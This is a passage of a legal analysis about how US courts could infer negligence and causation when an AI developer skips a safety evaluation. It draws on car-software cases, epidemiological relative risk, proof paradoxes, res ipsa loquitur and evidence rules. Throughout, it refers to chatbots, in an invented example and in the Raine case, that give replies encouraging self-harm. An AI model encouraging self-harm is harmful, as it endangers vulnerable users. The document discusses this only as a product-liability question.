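Several American courts have adopted this threshold, though Sridharan doubts they have let claimants win on it alone. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), a federal appeals court said that RR must exceed 2 for such a study to show causation, but the claimants' evidence fell short. In *Manko v. United States* (1986), another court endorsed the threshold, then adjusted the figure because an earlier viral illness could have caused the claimant's injuries.

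The odds calculation gives the probability that the software failed, and the formula gives the probability that good practice would have prevented that failure. In the invented crash, suppose companies built one car in six with poor practice, and that this made the software fail 2.5 times as often. Poor practice would then be present in a third of the cars whose software failed but only a sixth of those whose drivers made a mistake, which gives the likelihood ratio of 2 used above. The probability that the software failed is 57%, and if it did, there is a 60% chance that good practice would have prevented the failure. Multiplying the two gives a 34% chance that poor practice caused the crash. So the claimant could prove that the software failed without proving that poor practice caused the crash.

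The calculations would also give different results if every company used the same poor practice. The practice would then be just as common in crashes caused by drivers, so the process evidence would not help to decide between the two explanations. But the probability of causation would still be 60%, because good practice would have prevented most of the failures.

### Why epidemiologists object to the formula

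Most software practices have no reliable value of RR, as the research on coding rules showed. Even with a reliable value, the formula can give the wrong answer. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, describes using the formula without qualification as one of the most common errors that experts make in court, and says that judges and legislators have adopted it.

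The formula can miss cases where poor practice makes a harm happen sooner than it otherwise would have. Suppose a fault will disable ten of every 1,000 cars within ten years however the company builds them, but poor practice brings the fault forward from the ninth year to the second. A study that counts failures over ten years will find no difference, so RR will be 1 and the formula will give a zero probability that poor practice caused a given failure. Yet a driver who crashes in the second year because of the fault would not have crashed that day if the company had followed good practice.

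Green and colleagues raise this objection in their guide for judges, according to Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on a defence lawyer's blog. Tortini replies that researchers can calculate RR separately for different periods after exposure. *Cook v. United States* (1982) concerned a nerve disorder that sometimes followed swine flu vaccination. The court considered RR for cases with a similar delay after the injection, according to Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*. This is a good answer when such data exist, but they often won't for AI systems, which companies may replace within months.

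RR is also an average over people whose risks may be very different. Rothman and Greenland's *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2005) treats each cause as one of a set of conditions that produce the harm only when all are present. A cause's apparent strength then depends on how common the other conditions are.

For example, a chatbot might have a flaw that appears only in long conversations. With good practice, 1 in 100,000 conversations leads to harm, whatever their length. With poor practice, the rate is the same for short conversations but 11 in 100,000 for long ones. If 5% of conversations are long, the average rate under poor practice is 1.5 in 100,000. RR is then 1.5, and the formula gives a 33% probability that poor practice caused the harm, so every claimant would lose. But the probability is 91% for someone harmed after a long conversation, where RR is 11, and zero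 for someone harmed after a short one. If half of all conversations were long, the average RR would rise to 6 even though the flaw was the same.

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right group the reference class problem. A common answer is to use the narrowest group with reliable statistics, but narrower groups contain fewer cases, and each side will prefer the group that helps it. Comparing companies may also be misleading if those that skip tests have other weaknesses, such as less experienced staff, that raise their failure rates.

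If researchers have measured RR accurately for people in the claimant's position, the formula gives a minimum, because it counts only the extra cases. An RR of 1.5 therefore doesn't rule out poor practice as the probable cause, but the claimant needs other evidence to prove it, such as a conversation long enough to trigger the flaw.

### The three steps after a skipped evaluation

When a company has skipped a single evaluation, a court can ask what would probably have happened had the company run it. In the chatbot example, suppose the self-harm evaluation would have had a 0.8 probability of finding the problem. If it had found the problem, there is a 0.7 probability that the company would have made an effective change before release. With that change, there is a 0.8 probability that the user would not have injured herself. These numbers are also invented.

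| What would have happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| The evaluation misses the problem | 0.20 |
| The evaluation finds it, but the company makes no effective change | 0.24 |
| The company makes the change, but the user injures herself anyway | 0.11 |
| The company makes the change, and the user is unharmed | 0.45 |

Each step is likely, but the probability that all three would have happened is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.45. Three equally likely steps would each need a probability above about 0.79 for their combined probability to exceed one half. Jurors who considered the steps one at a time could find each more likely than not and wrongly conclude that the skipped evaluation probably caused the injury.

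This is a version of the conjunction paradox. In the usual example, a claimant proves two independent parts of a claim to a probability of 70% each. She has met the standard for both, but the probability that both are true is only 49%. Courts generally accept this result for separate elements such as breach and causation. The three steps here are all parts of one element, causation, so there is less reason to accept it.

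Cheng's solution, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to compare the claimant's account with each alternative separately. The user would then win, because 0.45 is higher than 0.20, 0.24 or 0.11. Urbaniak objects that the alternatives together may still be more probable than the claimant's account, as they are here, at 0.55. This seems a serious problem for a rule about causation, since the company should not lose merely because its conduct could have been harmless in three different ways.

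The user would do better to find evidence about the weakest step. If the company's records showed that it had fixed every serious problem its evaluations had found before, she might raise the second probability from 0.7 to 0.95, and the total to 0.61. But the same reasoning would help a company that habitually ignored bad results, because it could argue that running the evaluation would have made no difference. If the second probability were 0.2, the total would be only 0.13, even though that company had behaved worse.

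Courts face a similar question when a defendant fails to give a warning. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an American casebook, includes a claim that a county had not warned of a dangerous condition on its land. The trial court rejected the claim for lack of causation because the danger was obvious and the plaintiffs already knew about it, so a warning would have made no difference. The same defence is harder to accept from a company that relies on its own indifference to safety rather than on what the plaintiffs knew, but the arithmetic alone gives no reason to reject it.

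### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

Even a probability above 50% may not be enough for a verdict if it comes only from statistics. In a puzzle that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. There are no tickets and no witnesses. The probability that any spectator did not pay is 50.1%, so the organisers could apparently sue all 1,000 and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

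In another puzzle, a bus injures someone, and the only evidence of who owned it is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town. Most people think this should not be enough to hold the company liable. But Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) point out in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* that courts will accept an eyewitness who says the bus was blue, even if such witnesses are right only about 70% of the time.

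In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) argues that the statistics have no causal connection with the fact they are supposed to prove. A taxi's being red would explain why it looked red to a witness, but the number of red taxis in town has no such connection with the accident. A jury that relied on that number would be right only by luck, and Thomson thinks it unjust to impose liability on that basis, however high the probability.

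Enoch and colleagues ask instead whether we would have reached the same conclusion even if it were false. If another company's bus had caused the injury, the Blue Bus Company would still run 80% of the buses, so we would still blame it. An eyewitness would probably have reported a different colour, so Enoch and colleagues call the eyewitness's testimony sensitive. In a later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, Enoch and co-authors stress that sensitivity does not by itself justify a rule of evidence. They base their practical conclusions on the incentives that verdicts create.

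Smith defends a third view in *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, that evidence properly supports a conclusion if we would need a special explanation for the conclusion being false. If an eyewitness is wrong, there must be a reason, such as bad light or a lie. No special explanation is needed if the bus came from the other 20%.

In *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, Di Bello objects that this standard is too strict. On Smith's account, a DNA match that police find by searching a database does not meet it, and Di Bello argues that virtually no other trial evidence would either. Blome-Tillmann's *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox* offers a counterexample to Smith's account and concludes that it does not solve the puzzle.

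Others think we are wrong to distrust statistics, since eyewitnesses are often unreliable. Another response is that the claimant in the bus case should have found more evidence, and that a jury should be suspicious when it is missing. This argument is weaker against a chatbot user, because the company holds most of the evidence she would need.

### Is process evidence a bare statistic?

Process evidence differs from a market share because it concerns the company's conduct, which may have caused the harm. Thomson gives a similar example, in which the taxi company gave its drivers a party on the evening of the accident and the party turned into a drunken brawl. Thomson counts this as individualised evidence, because the party would explain why one of the company's taxis caused the accident.

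A skipped evaluation could explain a harmful reply in the same way. Violations of coding rules could also count as individualised evidence, even if they cause no bugs, as long as the same careless work produced both the violations and the fault. Thomson allows for such a common cause. But she also accepts that individualised evidence can be weak. A skipped evaluation may be connected to an injury in the right way and still leave its probability well below 50%.

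Process evidence does worse on the test of sensitivity. Toyota finished the Camry's software years before Bookout's crash, so Barr would have counted the same number of coding violations whichever pedal she had pressed. The count depends on how Toyota wrote the software, not on what caused the crash. The physical traces in the invented example do depend on the cause. If the driver had pressed the wrong pedal, the brakes would probably not have overheated, and the process evidence alone would give a probability of only 18%. A verdict based on both kinds of evidence is therefore much more sensitive to the truth than one based on process evidence alone.

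Smith's test gives a similar result. If a company skipped an evaluation but something else caused the injury, that usually needs no special explanation, because most products with gaps in their testing work well most of the time. The argument from incentives is more favourable to relying on poor practice as evidence, because a developer can avoid creating such evidence by developing its products properly, whereas a bus company cannot reduce its market share by driving carefully.

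A relative risk is more like the bus statistics. Suppose poor practice raises the number of injuries from six to 15 in every 1,000 users. The probability of causation is then 60% for each of the 15 injured users, so all of them could win in court, although only nine would have escaped injury under good practice. Sridharan points out that courts nevertheless accept such evidence in toxic chemical cases, usually from a medical expert who has also ruled out other plausible causes. Sridharan argues that courts accept it because the expert answers the question before the court, whether the chemical probably caused the illness, and the defendant can challenge that answer in cross-examination. Jurors who hear only about market shares have to supply the missing assumptions themselves.

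On this view, Barr's opinion supported a finding on causation better than Koopman's evidence did, because only Barr answered the court's question, and Toyota's lawyers could challenge his reasons.

Clear evidence that a company behaved badly may not justify requiring less proof that it caused a particular harm. Thomson imagines two men who independently shoot at the same victim. One fires 95 pellets and the other fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim. Both men are guilty of attempted murder, and there is a 95% chance that the fatal pellet came from the first man's gun. Thomson still thinks it would be wrong to convict him of murder on that figure alone. Civil courts require less certainty than criminal courts, but Sridharan doubts that they generally accept bare statistics more readily once a claimant has proved negligence. In the 1945 Massachusetts case that inspired the blue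 bus puzzle, the evidence of who owned the bus was so weak that the court never decided whether the driver had been negligent.

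## Court rules that let fault or cause be inferred

American courts have rules, most of which predate computers, about when a jury may infer carelessness, a defect or a cause from other facts. Courts rarely ask jurors to multiply probabilities. Under res ipsa loquitur and the malfunction doctrine, jurors reason from the accident, so a company's development records have little bearing. The rules on statutory violations, industry custom and increased risk start from the company's conduct, so they are more useful to someone whose best evidence is that the company skipped a test.

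### Res ipsa loquitur

In 1863 an English court heard the case of a passer-by hit by a barrel of flour that fell from a merchant's window. He could not show what the merchant's staff had done wrong. The court treated the fall itself as evidence of negligence and left the merchant to prove any innocent explanation. Lawyers call this reasoning res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

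The modern American version appears in section 17 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by judges, lawyers and academics. Jurors may infer negligence if the accident is of a type that ordinarily results from the negligence of a certain class of people, and the defendant is the relevant member of that class. Twerski (2009), in *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, points out that such a generalisation is weak in that it reveals nothing about what this defendant did on the day. Some states add conditions. In New Jersey, according to Coleman (1999), in *Myrlak v. Port Auth. of NY and NJ*, the defendant must also have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, and there must be no sign that the claimant caused it.

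In most states, jurors may decline to infer negligence even if the defendant offers no evidence. California instead presumes negligence. According to CACI, the state's model jury instructions, this presumption disappears once the defendant produces enough evidence to support a finding that it was not negligent or that its negligence did not cause the accident. The claimant must then prove negligence without the presumption.

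Courts can also disagree about how much contrary evidence is enough to end a case. Suppose a plane crashes during a storm that could have produced wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. The Restatement's commentary suggests letting the jury weigh the storm against the generalisation that planes crash because of negligence. Twerski thinks the judge should hesitate to let them, because jurors have no rational way to weigh a generalisation against hard evidence about this crash.

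The chatbot user could meet the control requirement more easily than a car owner, because the chatbot was running on the company's own servers when it replied to her. She would have more trouble showing that this type of accident ordinarily results from negligence. Jurors know enough about barrels to judge why they fall, but they have no experience of how often a carefully developed chatbot encourages self-harm. Experts may fill such gaps in medical cases, as New York Courts' *Res Ipsa Loquitor* explains. But an expert on chatbots would have to admit that careful developers' models also produce harmful replies, and that nobody has good figures on how many of these replies result from carelessness.

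Evidence of the skipped evaluation would not solve this problem, because the inference depends on what usually causes such replies across the industry. Even if the jury inferred that carelessness caused the replies, she would still have to prove that the replies led her to injure herself.

### The malfunction doctrine

Section 3 of the Restatement's volume on product liability contains a similar rule for defects. Jurors may infer, without proof of a specific defect, that a defect present at the time of sale caused the harm if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and did not result solely from other causes.

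New Jersey's highest court adopted this rule in *Myrlak*. The back of John Myrlak's office chair gave way while he was at work. Several people had used the chair around the clock for five weeks, and his expert could not find a defect. Justice Coleman explained that res ipsa loquitur did not fit the claim because it concerns a defendant's conduct, while strict liability concerns the product. Section 3 instead lets jurors infer that a defect caused the accident and that the defect was there when the chair left the manufacturer. The burden of proof stays with the claimant.

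The claim in *Metropolitan Property & Casualty Insurance Co. v. Deere & Co.* (Zarella, 2011) failed on the second inference. A fire damaged a family's house in Connecticut, and their insurer blamed a lawn tractor they had bought new five years earlier. Its investigators traced the fire to the tractor and ruled out every cause within it except the electrical system, most of which had burned. The jury awarded about $750,000.

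Connecticut's highest court accepted the malfunction doctrine but overturned the verdict. Jurors could infer that an electrical failure had started the fire, but nothing suggested that the fault existed when the tractor was sold. It had run well for years and gave trouble only after a tune-up. Zarella wrote that a claimant must show that the other reasonably possible causes are unlikely, but need not rule out every remote possibility. Zarella also rejected the idea that lost evidence should count in the claimant's favour, because a fire that destroys a product does not make a defect more likely and may equally have destroyed the manufacturer's best defence.

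Zarella lists the circumstantial evidence a claimant might use: the product's history, how it malfunctioned, similar malfunctions in similar products, its age, and the most likely causes of the failure. All of this evidence concerns products and accidents, so a claimant who had only a record of poor development practice would have none of it.

Age matters much less for software, which does not wear out. A chatbot's owner cannot neglect its maintenance either, since the company makes all the changes. So if the user can show that the chatbot malfunctioned, she should have little trouble attributing the fault to the company.

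A malfunction is harder to identify when a chatbot can say almost anything. Under the New York version of the doctrine, the claimant shows that the product did not perform as its manufacturer intended. Development records that include the company's written behaviour rules would help her show this directly. If those rules forbade the chatbot to encourage self-harm, replies encouraging it were plainly not what the company intended. The company could respond that she had deliberately evaded its safeguards, but the jury could check this against the transcript.

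*Myrlak* and *Deere* were about manufacturing defects, but a court would probably treat the chatbot's flaw as a design defect. Courts differ over whether jurors may infer a design defect in the same way, which is why Selna had to predict in *St. John* what Georgia's highest court would do.

### When courts demand a specific defect

A federal appeals court applying New York law did allow the inference in a case about a product's design. In *Jarvis v. Ford Motor Company* (Sotomayor, 2002), Kathleen Jarvis started her six-day-old Ford Aerostar van in her driveway in 1991. She testified that the engine suddenly revved and the van took off, and that pumping the brake with both feet did not stop it. Ford said she had pressed the accelerator by mistake.

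Her expert, Samuel Sero, proposed that two simultaneous electrical faults in the cruise control could have opened the throttle and left no trace. Sero had reproduced the effect on a model of the circuit. But no physical evidence showed that either fault had occurred in Jarvis's van, and the federal car safety regulator had called the combination "virtually impossible". Ford's expert acknowledged that, as far as he knew, the company had not tested for this combination in its standard analysis of possible failures.

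The jury found Ford negligent and 65% responsible. The trial judge overturned the verdict because Jarvis had not shown that the two faults were likely to happen. The appeals court restored it. Sotomayor wrote that Jarvis did not have to prove which defect had made the van accelerate, and that if jurors believed her feet were on the brake, they must have rejected Ford's explanation. The jurors had also heard from five other people whose Aerostars had accelerated by themselves, and Ford had received reports of the same problem in 560 of the vans.

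Ford's failure to test for the fault Sero described was relevant to breach, because the judge had told the jurors that they could find negligence if Ford had not taken reasonable care in designing, inspecting or testing the cruise control. But this omission played a small part in Sotomayor's reasoning on breach, which relied instead on a switch costing a few dollars that would have cut the power to the cruise control when it was not in use. Sotomayor added that Jarvis would have needed more scientific evidence if rescuers had found her unconscious, with no memory of the accident and no witnesses.

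Two federal cases in Georgia came closer to that situation. Both concerned fires in parked Ford vehicles and a cruise-control switch that had led Ford to recall more than 730,000 vehicles. In *Meade v. Ford Motor Company*, Thrash (2011) dismissed a claim over a truck that burned almost eight years after its owner bought it. Two experts blamed the switch, but neither said it was defective. Thrash held that jurors could not infer a defect in such a complicated part from ordinary experience, and that a switch may fail after several years because of poor maintenance or misuse.

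In *Justice et al v. Ford Motor Company et al* (Thrash, 2012), a family's expert again blamed the switch but offered no opinion on how Ford had designed or made it. Thrash would not let jurors infer a defect when the expert had declined to do so. Georgia's exception for failures that destroy the evidence of their own cause, which Selna later extended in *St. John*, did not apply because the relevant part had survived the fire. An insurance investigator's office destroyed the part in 2010, more than three years after the family sued, and the family's expert had had plenty of time to examine it.

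These rulings differ from *Jarvis* partly because the facts were different. Jarvis's van was almost new and she could describe what it did, while nobody saw the Georgia fires start. But Thrash also imposed a stricter rule, requiring an expert to testify that the product was defective and that the defect caused the failure. For a design claim, the expert must also weigh the product's risks against its usefulness.

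In such a court, the user would need an expert who had tested the chatbot, found that it tended to encourage self-harm in conversations like hers, and could describe a safer design. Her transcript and the amended release plan would not be enough on their own.

Thrash also refused to consider reports by Ford and the regulator on fires in other vehicles, because Meade had no independent proof that his truck had the same defect. This objection should be weaker in a chatbot case, because all users of the same version of a model are using the same numerical parameters, whereas two switches from one factory can differ. Company incident reports showing that this version encouraged other people to harm themselves would therefore be evidence about the same product the user was talking to.

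### Breaking a statute: negligence per se

When a company has broken a statute, jurors may not need to decide what reasonable care required. Under section 14 of the Restatement, as Twerski quotes it, violating a statute without an excuse is negligence if the statute was designed to protect against the type of accident that followed and the victim is in the class of people it was meant to protect. The jury still has to decide whether the violation caused the injury.

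Section 15 lists the excuses for violating a statute. Two suit AI companies: the defendant took reasonable care in trying to comply, or the authorities presented the requirements to the public in a confusing way. A defendant is also excused if complying would have been more dangerous than not complying. The remaining excuses cover children, people with disabilities, and defendants who had no reason to know the facts that made the statute apply.

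Twerski criticises the use of statutes that only require a result. A law that requires a car to have good brakes does not specify what its owner must do, since brakes can fail despite every precaution. If the law instead required six inspections a year, a court could sensibly use it as a standard of care. By the same reasoning, a statute that required chatbots to be safe for vulnerable users would be a poor basis for negligence per se, but one that required a self-harm evaluation before release would be a good one.

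No such statute existed in the chatbot example. If the only testing law dealt with chatbots helping people make biological weapons, breaking it would not make the company negligent towards the user, because lawmakers would have written it to prevent a different type of harm.

Judges sometimes refuse to apply a statute because causation would be too hard to decide. Twerski discusses *Stachniewicz v. Mar-Cam Corp.* (1971), an Oregon case in which a man was injured in a bar fight. The court declined to apply a statute against serving visibly drunk customers because it was nearly impossible to tell whether the attacker would have caused the injury without the extra drinks. It did apply a regulation requiring bars to prevent disorderly conduct. A chatbot company might similarly argue that nobody can tell what its product added to a user's existing depression.

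### Industry custom

Without a statute, the user could try to show that other developers run the evaluation the company skipped. Jurors may infer a lack of care when a company does less for safety than is normal in its industry. The company may answer that there is no settled custom, that other developers run the evaluation for reasons unrelated to safety, or that it took an equally good precaution instead.

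Following custom is evidence of care but not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither had a working radio, so the crews had missed the weather forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, still held the tugs' owners responsible because an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

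Hand later gave a formula under which a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a three-week delay would cost the chatbot company $3 million, and the evaluation would on average prevent five injuries that cost $1 million each. Skipping the evaluation would then be negligent even if every competitor skipped it too. Toyota's evidence that only five carmakers followed MISRA's coding rules was therefore relevant but not decisive, because an industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question.

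Industry custom is harder to establish for AI than for tugboats because developers' methods change quickly and much of their testing is private, although system cards reveal some of it. The company's own release plan shows that its staff thought the evaluation was worthwhile. Courts often admit a company's internal rules as evidence of what was reasonable but generally do not treat them as the legal standard, since a company may choose to do more than the law requires.

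### When the breach raised the very risk that occurred

Negligence per se and custom help to prove breach, while another line of cases makes it easier to prove causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (Calabresi, 1998), a Navy hospital had told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum dose of the drug Danocrine. She developed a rare lung disease, primary pulmonary hypertension, and died. The government admitted negligence but denied that it had caused her illness. Too few people had taken such a high dose for anyone to compare rates of disease, and nobody had previously linked the drug to primary pulmonary hypertension.

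Calabresi divided causation into two steps. The first was whether Danocrine had made Zuchowicz ill at all. The court found the evidence for this sufficient because a lung specialist had ruled out the known drug-related causes and the timing of her symptoms resembled that of other lung diseases caused by drugs.

The second step was to decide whether the overdose, and not just the drug, was to blame. Calabresi relied on a general rule that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular type of accident, and an accident of that type happens, a court or jury may find that the negligence caused it. The defendant must then produce evidence that it did not. His example is a driver without lights who collides with another vehicle at night. The driver could answer that a full moon or bright street lamps had made the lights unnecessary.

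Abraham (2013), in *Self-Proving Causation*, doubts that the result in *Zuchowicz* had a good enough basis, but defends the rule within limits. Abraham traces the rule to an 1885 Louisiana case in which a railway told passengers to hurry down unlit stairs at two in the morning and a woman fell. She might have fallen in daylight too, but the court held that this possibility did not defeat her claim where the negligence "greatly multiplies the chances of accident".

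Abraham gives two reasons why most negligence does not qualify. Some careless acts, such as speeding, create many different risks, so the carelessness is weak evidence of what caused a particular collision. Other acts are negligent because the possible harm is very serious and the precaution is cheap, even though they raise the probability of harm only slightly. In one case, a cruise line put too few adhesive strips in a bathtub, and a passenger slipped. She lost because she could not show that she had been standing on a bare patch.

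Defendants can also win by describing the situation more precisely. In one case, the victim of an assault in a college dormitory blamed poor security. The college won without a trial because there was evidence that residents had committed earlier assaults, which better locks on the outer doors would not have stopped.

The policy argument for the rule is that some careless defendants would otherwise never pay damages. Abraham borrows the term "recurring miss" for negligence that causes a predictable share of injuries, though no one can prove which ones. Skipping safety tests could be negligence of this kind, since a company that does so may injure many users, none of whom can show that the missing test would have prevented their injury.

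The user's case fits Calabresi's two steps quite well. She would first have to prove by ordinary evidence, without help from the rule, that the chatbot's replies led to her injury. The second step is to decide whether skipping the evaluation made the difference. The evaluation's purpose was to catch replies that encourage self-harm, and the chatbot then gave such replies, so the company would have to produce evidence that the evaluation would have changed nothing. For example, it could run the evaluation now on a preserved copy of the model and show that the chatbot passes.

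She would have more trouble meeting the requirement that negligence greatly multiply the risk. Abraham's sources do not define "greatly". In the earlier invented example, there was a 45% chance that running the evaluation would have prevented her injury, so skipping it multiplied her risk by about 1.8. That is just short of the doubling that some courts require in drug cases. The parents' case in *Raine* fits less well, because hurrying a whole programme of safety tests is more like speeding, in that it increases many risks besides encouragement of self-harm.

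California's highest court helped claimants further in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A man and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and no sign warning of this, although state law required one or the other. Nobody saw them drown. The court shifted the burden of proof to the motel, which had to prove that its violation had not caused the deaths. A defendant that offers no evidence loses under *Haft*, whereas under Calabresi's rule a jury may still reject the claimant's account.

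The court's main reason was that a lifeguard would also have been a witness, so the motel's breach had created the gap in the evidence. Skipping an evaluation likewise removes both a safeguard and a source of evidence, because the results would have shown whether the chatbot had the flaw. The question of how far courts should hold such gaps against a company arises whenever records are missing.

### Keeping out evidence of general carelessness

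A claimant can use these rules only with evidence that the judge admits. Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence forbids using someone's character, or their other wrongs, to prove they behaved the same way on a particular occasion. Courts usually apply it to companies too. The user could not tell jurors that the company had skipped evaluations of three earlier chatbots and was therefore probably careless with this one. She could use the same facts for another purpose, such as showing that the company already knew what happened when it skipped evaluations.

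The amended release plan for her own chatbot raises no such problem, because deleting the evaluation is the conduct she is suing over. The coding violations in the Camry's software were likewise evidence about the product in the case. Evidence of a poor safety culture comes closer to character evidence. Testimony that Toyota's investigator ruled out software when he examined complaints describes how the company handled this danger, but a general claim that its managers did not care about safety would be much more like an attack on character.

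Rule 406 allows evidence of an organisation's routine practice to prove that it followed the practice on a particular occasion. The practice has to be regular, so three skipped evaluations would probably not be enough. The rule might help the user more in proving what the company would have done with a bad result, since a long and consistent record of fixing such problems could count as a routine practice.

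A judge may also exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. This rule formally addresses Cummings's worry about how a long list of faults would affect a jury.

Rule 702 requires expert evidence to meet a test of reliability. Calabresi lists the Supreme Court's factors from *Daubert* (1993): whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known error rate, and whether experts generally accept it. In *Zuchowicz*, the appeals court gave the trial judge a good deal of discretion and followed an earlier decision that had left faults in an expert's method for the fact-finder to weigh. A 2023 amendment to the rule states that whoever calls the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets the test. The amendment's drafters thought that too many judges had been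 leaving this question to juries.

Experts can satisfy the test by limiting what they claim. The judge in *Jarvis* let Sero testify that the two electrical faults could make a van accelerate, which is evidence of general causation. The judge noted that Sero did not propose to say how likely the faults were to have caused this accident. The user's expert could similarly report how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm in replays of her conversation. To testify that skipping the evaluation caused her injury, the expert would also need data on how often such evaluations find such flaws and how well developers fix them.

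### Extending the rules to AI

Academics disagree about whether AI needs new legal rules. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that the general rules of the common law are adequate, and that legal change in response to technology should be rare and modest. Hilbert thinks existing law can handle most cases but that four gaps call for reform, including the difficulty of proving fault inside an opaque model. Rustad (2023), in *Products Liability for Software Defects in Driverless Cars*, proposes strict liability for companies that supply dangerously defective software for such cars, and would bar them from disclaiming responsibility by contract.

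The law may need the least change for driverless cars. In *Jarvis* and the Toyota cases, the main alternative explanation was that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. Rustad notes that a fully autonomous car will have no brake pedal or steering wheel. If one swerves off an empty road into a telephone pole, and investigators find no mechanical fault or sign of hacking, a jury could infer a software defect under the existing malfunction doctrine.

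A broader rule applying res ipsa loquitur to any harmful output from an AI system would be hard to justify. The doctrine lets a court infer negligence only if such outputs ordinarily result from it, and careful developers cannot yet prevent all of them. Res ipsa would become more reasonable for a particular type of failure once developers knew how to prevent it cheaply, since a company whose product still failed in that way would probably have been careless.

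Courts could also presume that an AI system was defective whenever it produces a seriously harmful output, unless the developer proves otherwise. Developers often cannot explain a particular output any better than claimants can, so whichever side has to explain the mechanism will usually lose. If developers could rebut the presumption only by tracing the cause, they would in practice pay for every such harm, however careful they had been. Zarella similarly warned that courts could extend the malfunction doctrine so far that manufacturers became insurers of their products.

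A narrower presumption would combine the accident with the process evidence, as Calabresi's rule already does for causation. If a developer skipped a test for a specific danger and that danger then occurred, a court would presume that the test would have revealed the flaw and that the developer would have repaired it. The developer could rebut this by running the test late on the original model or by showing that known repairs do not work, and would not have to explain any single reply. The presumption would cover only the questions that the skipped test left unanswered, so the user would still have to prove that the chatbot's replies led to her injury. The European Union has legislated presumptions of defect and causation, with its own conditions.

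## Missing tests and missing records

A company can leave a gap in the evidence by never running a test, or by failing to make or keep a record of something that did happen. American courts have mostly refused to treat a skipped test as a wrong in itself. They do more about missing records, but usually only if a company destroyed them on purpose or had a legal duty to keep them.

### Why failure to test is rarely a claim of its own

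In December 1999 a fork slid off a John Deere forklift and hit Javier Villegas, severing his spinal cord. He sued Deere for designing the forklift negligently and, separately, for failing to test the system that held the fork in place. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the testing claim in a single sentence in *Villegas v. Deere & Company* (2005), because Georgia does not recognise a claim for negligent testing. It sent the design claim to trial because there was evidence that Deere's engineers had helped another company design the machine. Villegas won, and the Eleventh Circuit rejected Deere's appeal in *Villegas v. Deere & Co* (2006).

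(Selna, applying Georgia law in *St. John* in 2013, thought the state had no separate claim for negligent design either. But Villegas had dropped his strict liability claim, and Mrs St. John's executor had not.)

A Pennsylvania appeals court reached the same result on testing in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2010), a prescription drug case. The claimant had cited a 1973 federal decision to argue that failure to test was a valid claim. Bexis (2010), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, welcomed the ruling as one of two that summer that rejected failure to test as a claim separate from design or warning claims. Pennsylvania's highest court later revived part of the case, on the theory that a company must not sell a drug it knows or should know is too dangerous for anyone to take.

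The logic behind these rulings is that a separate claim for a missing test seems to add nothing, whatever the test would have revealed. If it would have revealed a danger, the company should have changed the design or warned people, and the claimant can sue over its failure to do so. If it would have revealed nothing, the company would have sold the same product and the injury would have happened anyway.

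This works well enough while someone can still run the test. An expert can examine a forklift years later, and the chatbot user's expert could run the skipped self-harm evaluation on the same version of the chatbot. If the company has deleted that version, nobody can find out what the evaluation would have shown. The user then has trouble proving a defect, and she cannot sue over the missing result either.

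A plaintiff can use a skipped test as evidence in a design or negligence claim, as in *St. John* and *Jarvis*, but in states like Georgia she cannot recover damages for the skipped test alone.

### Why it can pay not to know

Companies may respond to these rules by testing less. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and partly blamed the law of causation. A claimant needs scientific research showing that a chemical can cause an illness like hers. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, so if it does none, the claimant usually has no case, a result Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

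Wagner also describes a "penalty for knowledge": a worrying test result gives claimants evidence they lacked, while a reassuring one does not reliably protect the company. Only some states accept the defence that a manufacturer did all the testing that science then allowed, and a jury may decide that a good testing programme fell slightly short.

Wagner distinguishes questions that science cannot practically answer from those that remain open only because nobody paid for basic tests, and does not expect companies to answer the first kind. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to feed it to three million animals and compare them with three million others. The same arithmetic makes very rare software failures impossible to test for. Courts make the claimant bear the consequences of both kinds of uncertainty.

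*Raine* illustrates how a developer can be penalized for what it knows. OpenAI ran moderation software that flagged 377 messages, and Adam's parents can now point to those flags. A developer that never checked its users' messages would have had no flags to disclose.

The immunity is weaker for chatbots than for chemicals. Wagner accepts that her argument may not hold for harms that appear immediately after exposure, because their causes are easier to establish. Testing a chatbot is also much faster. A government study of one chemical took about six to eight years, whereas the skipped evaluation would have taken three weeks. An outsider with access to the model could run a similar evaluation, so a chatbot company's ignorance protects it mainly when outsiders lack that access.

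### Paying for ignorance without proof of causation

Margaret Berger, a scholar of evidence law, proposed a drastic remedy in *Eliminating General Causation*, an essay also published in 1997. A company would be liable for failing to develop and share the significant information that people need to assess a product's risks. A claimant would not have to prove that the product had caused her illness, so a company could no longer protect itself by having no studies. Berger thought that a company acts wrongly when it exposes people to a product without finding out its risks, even if the product later turns out to be safe.

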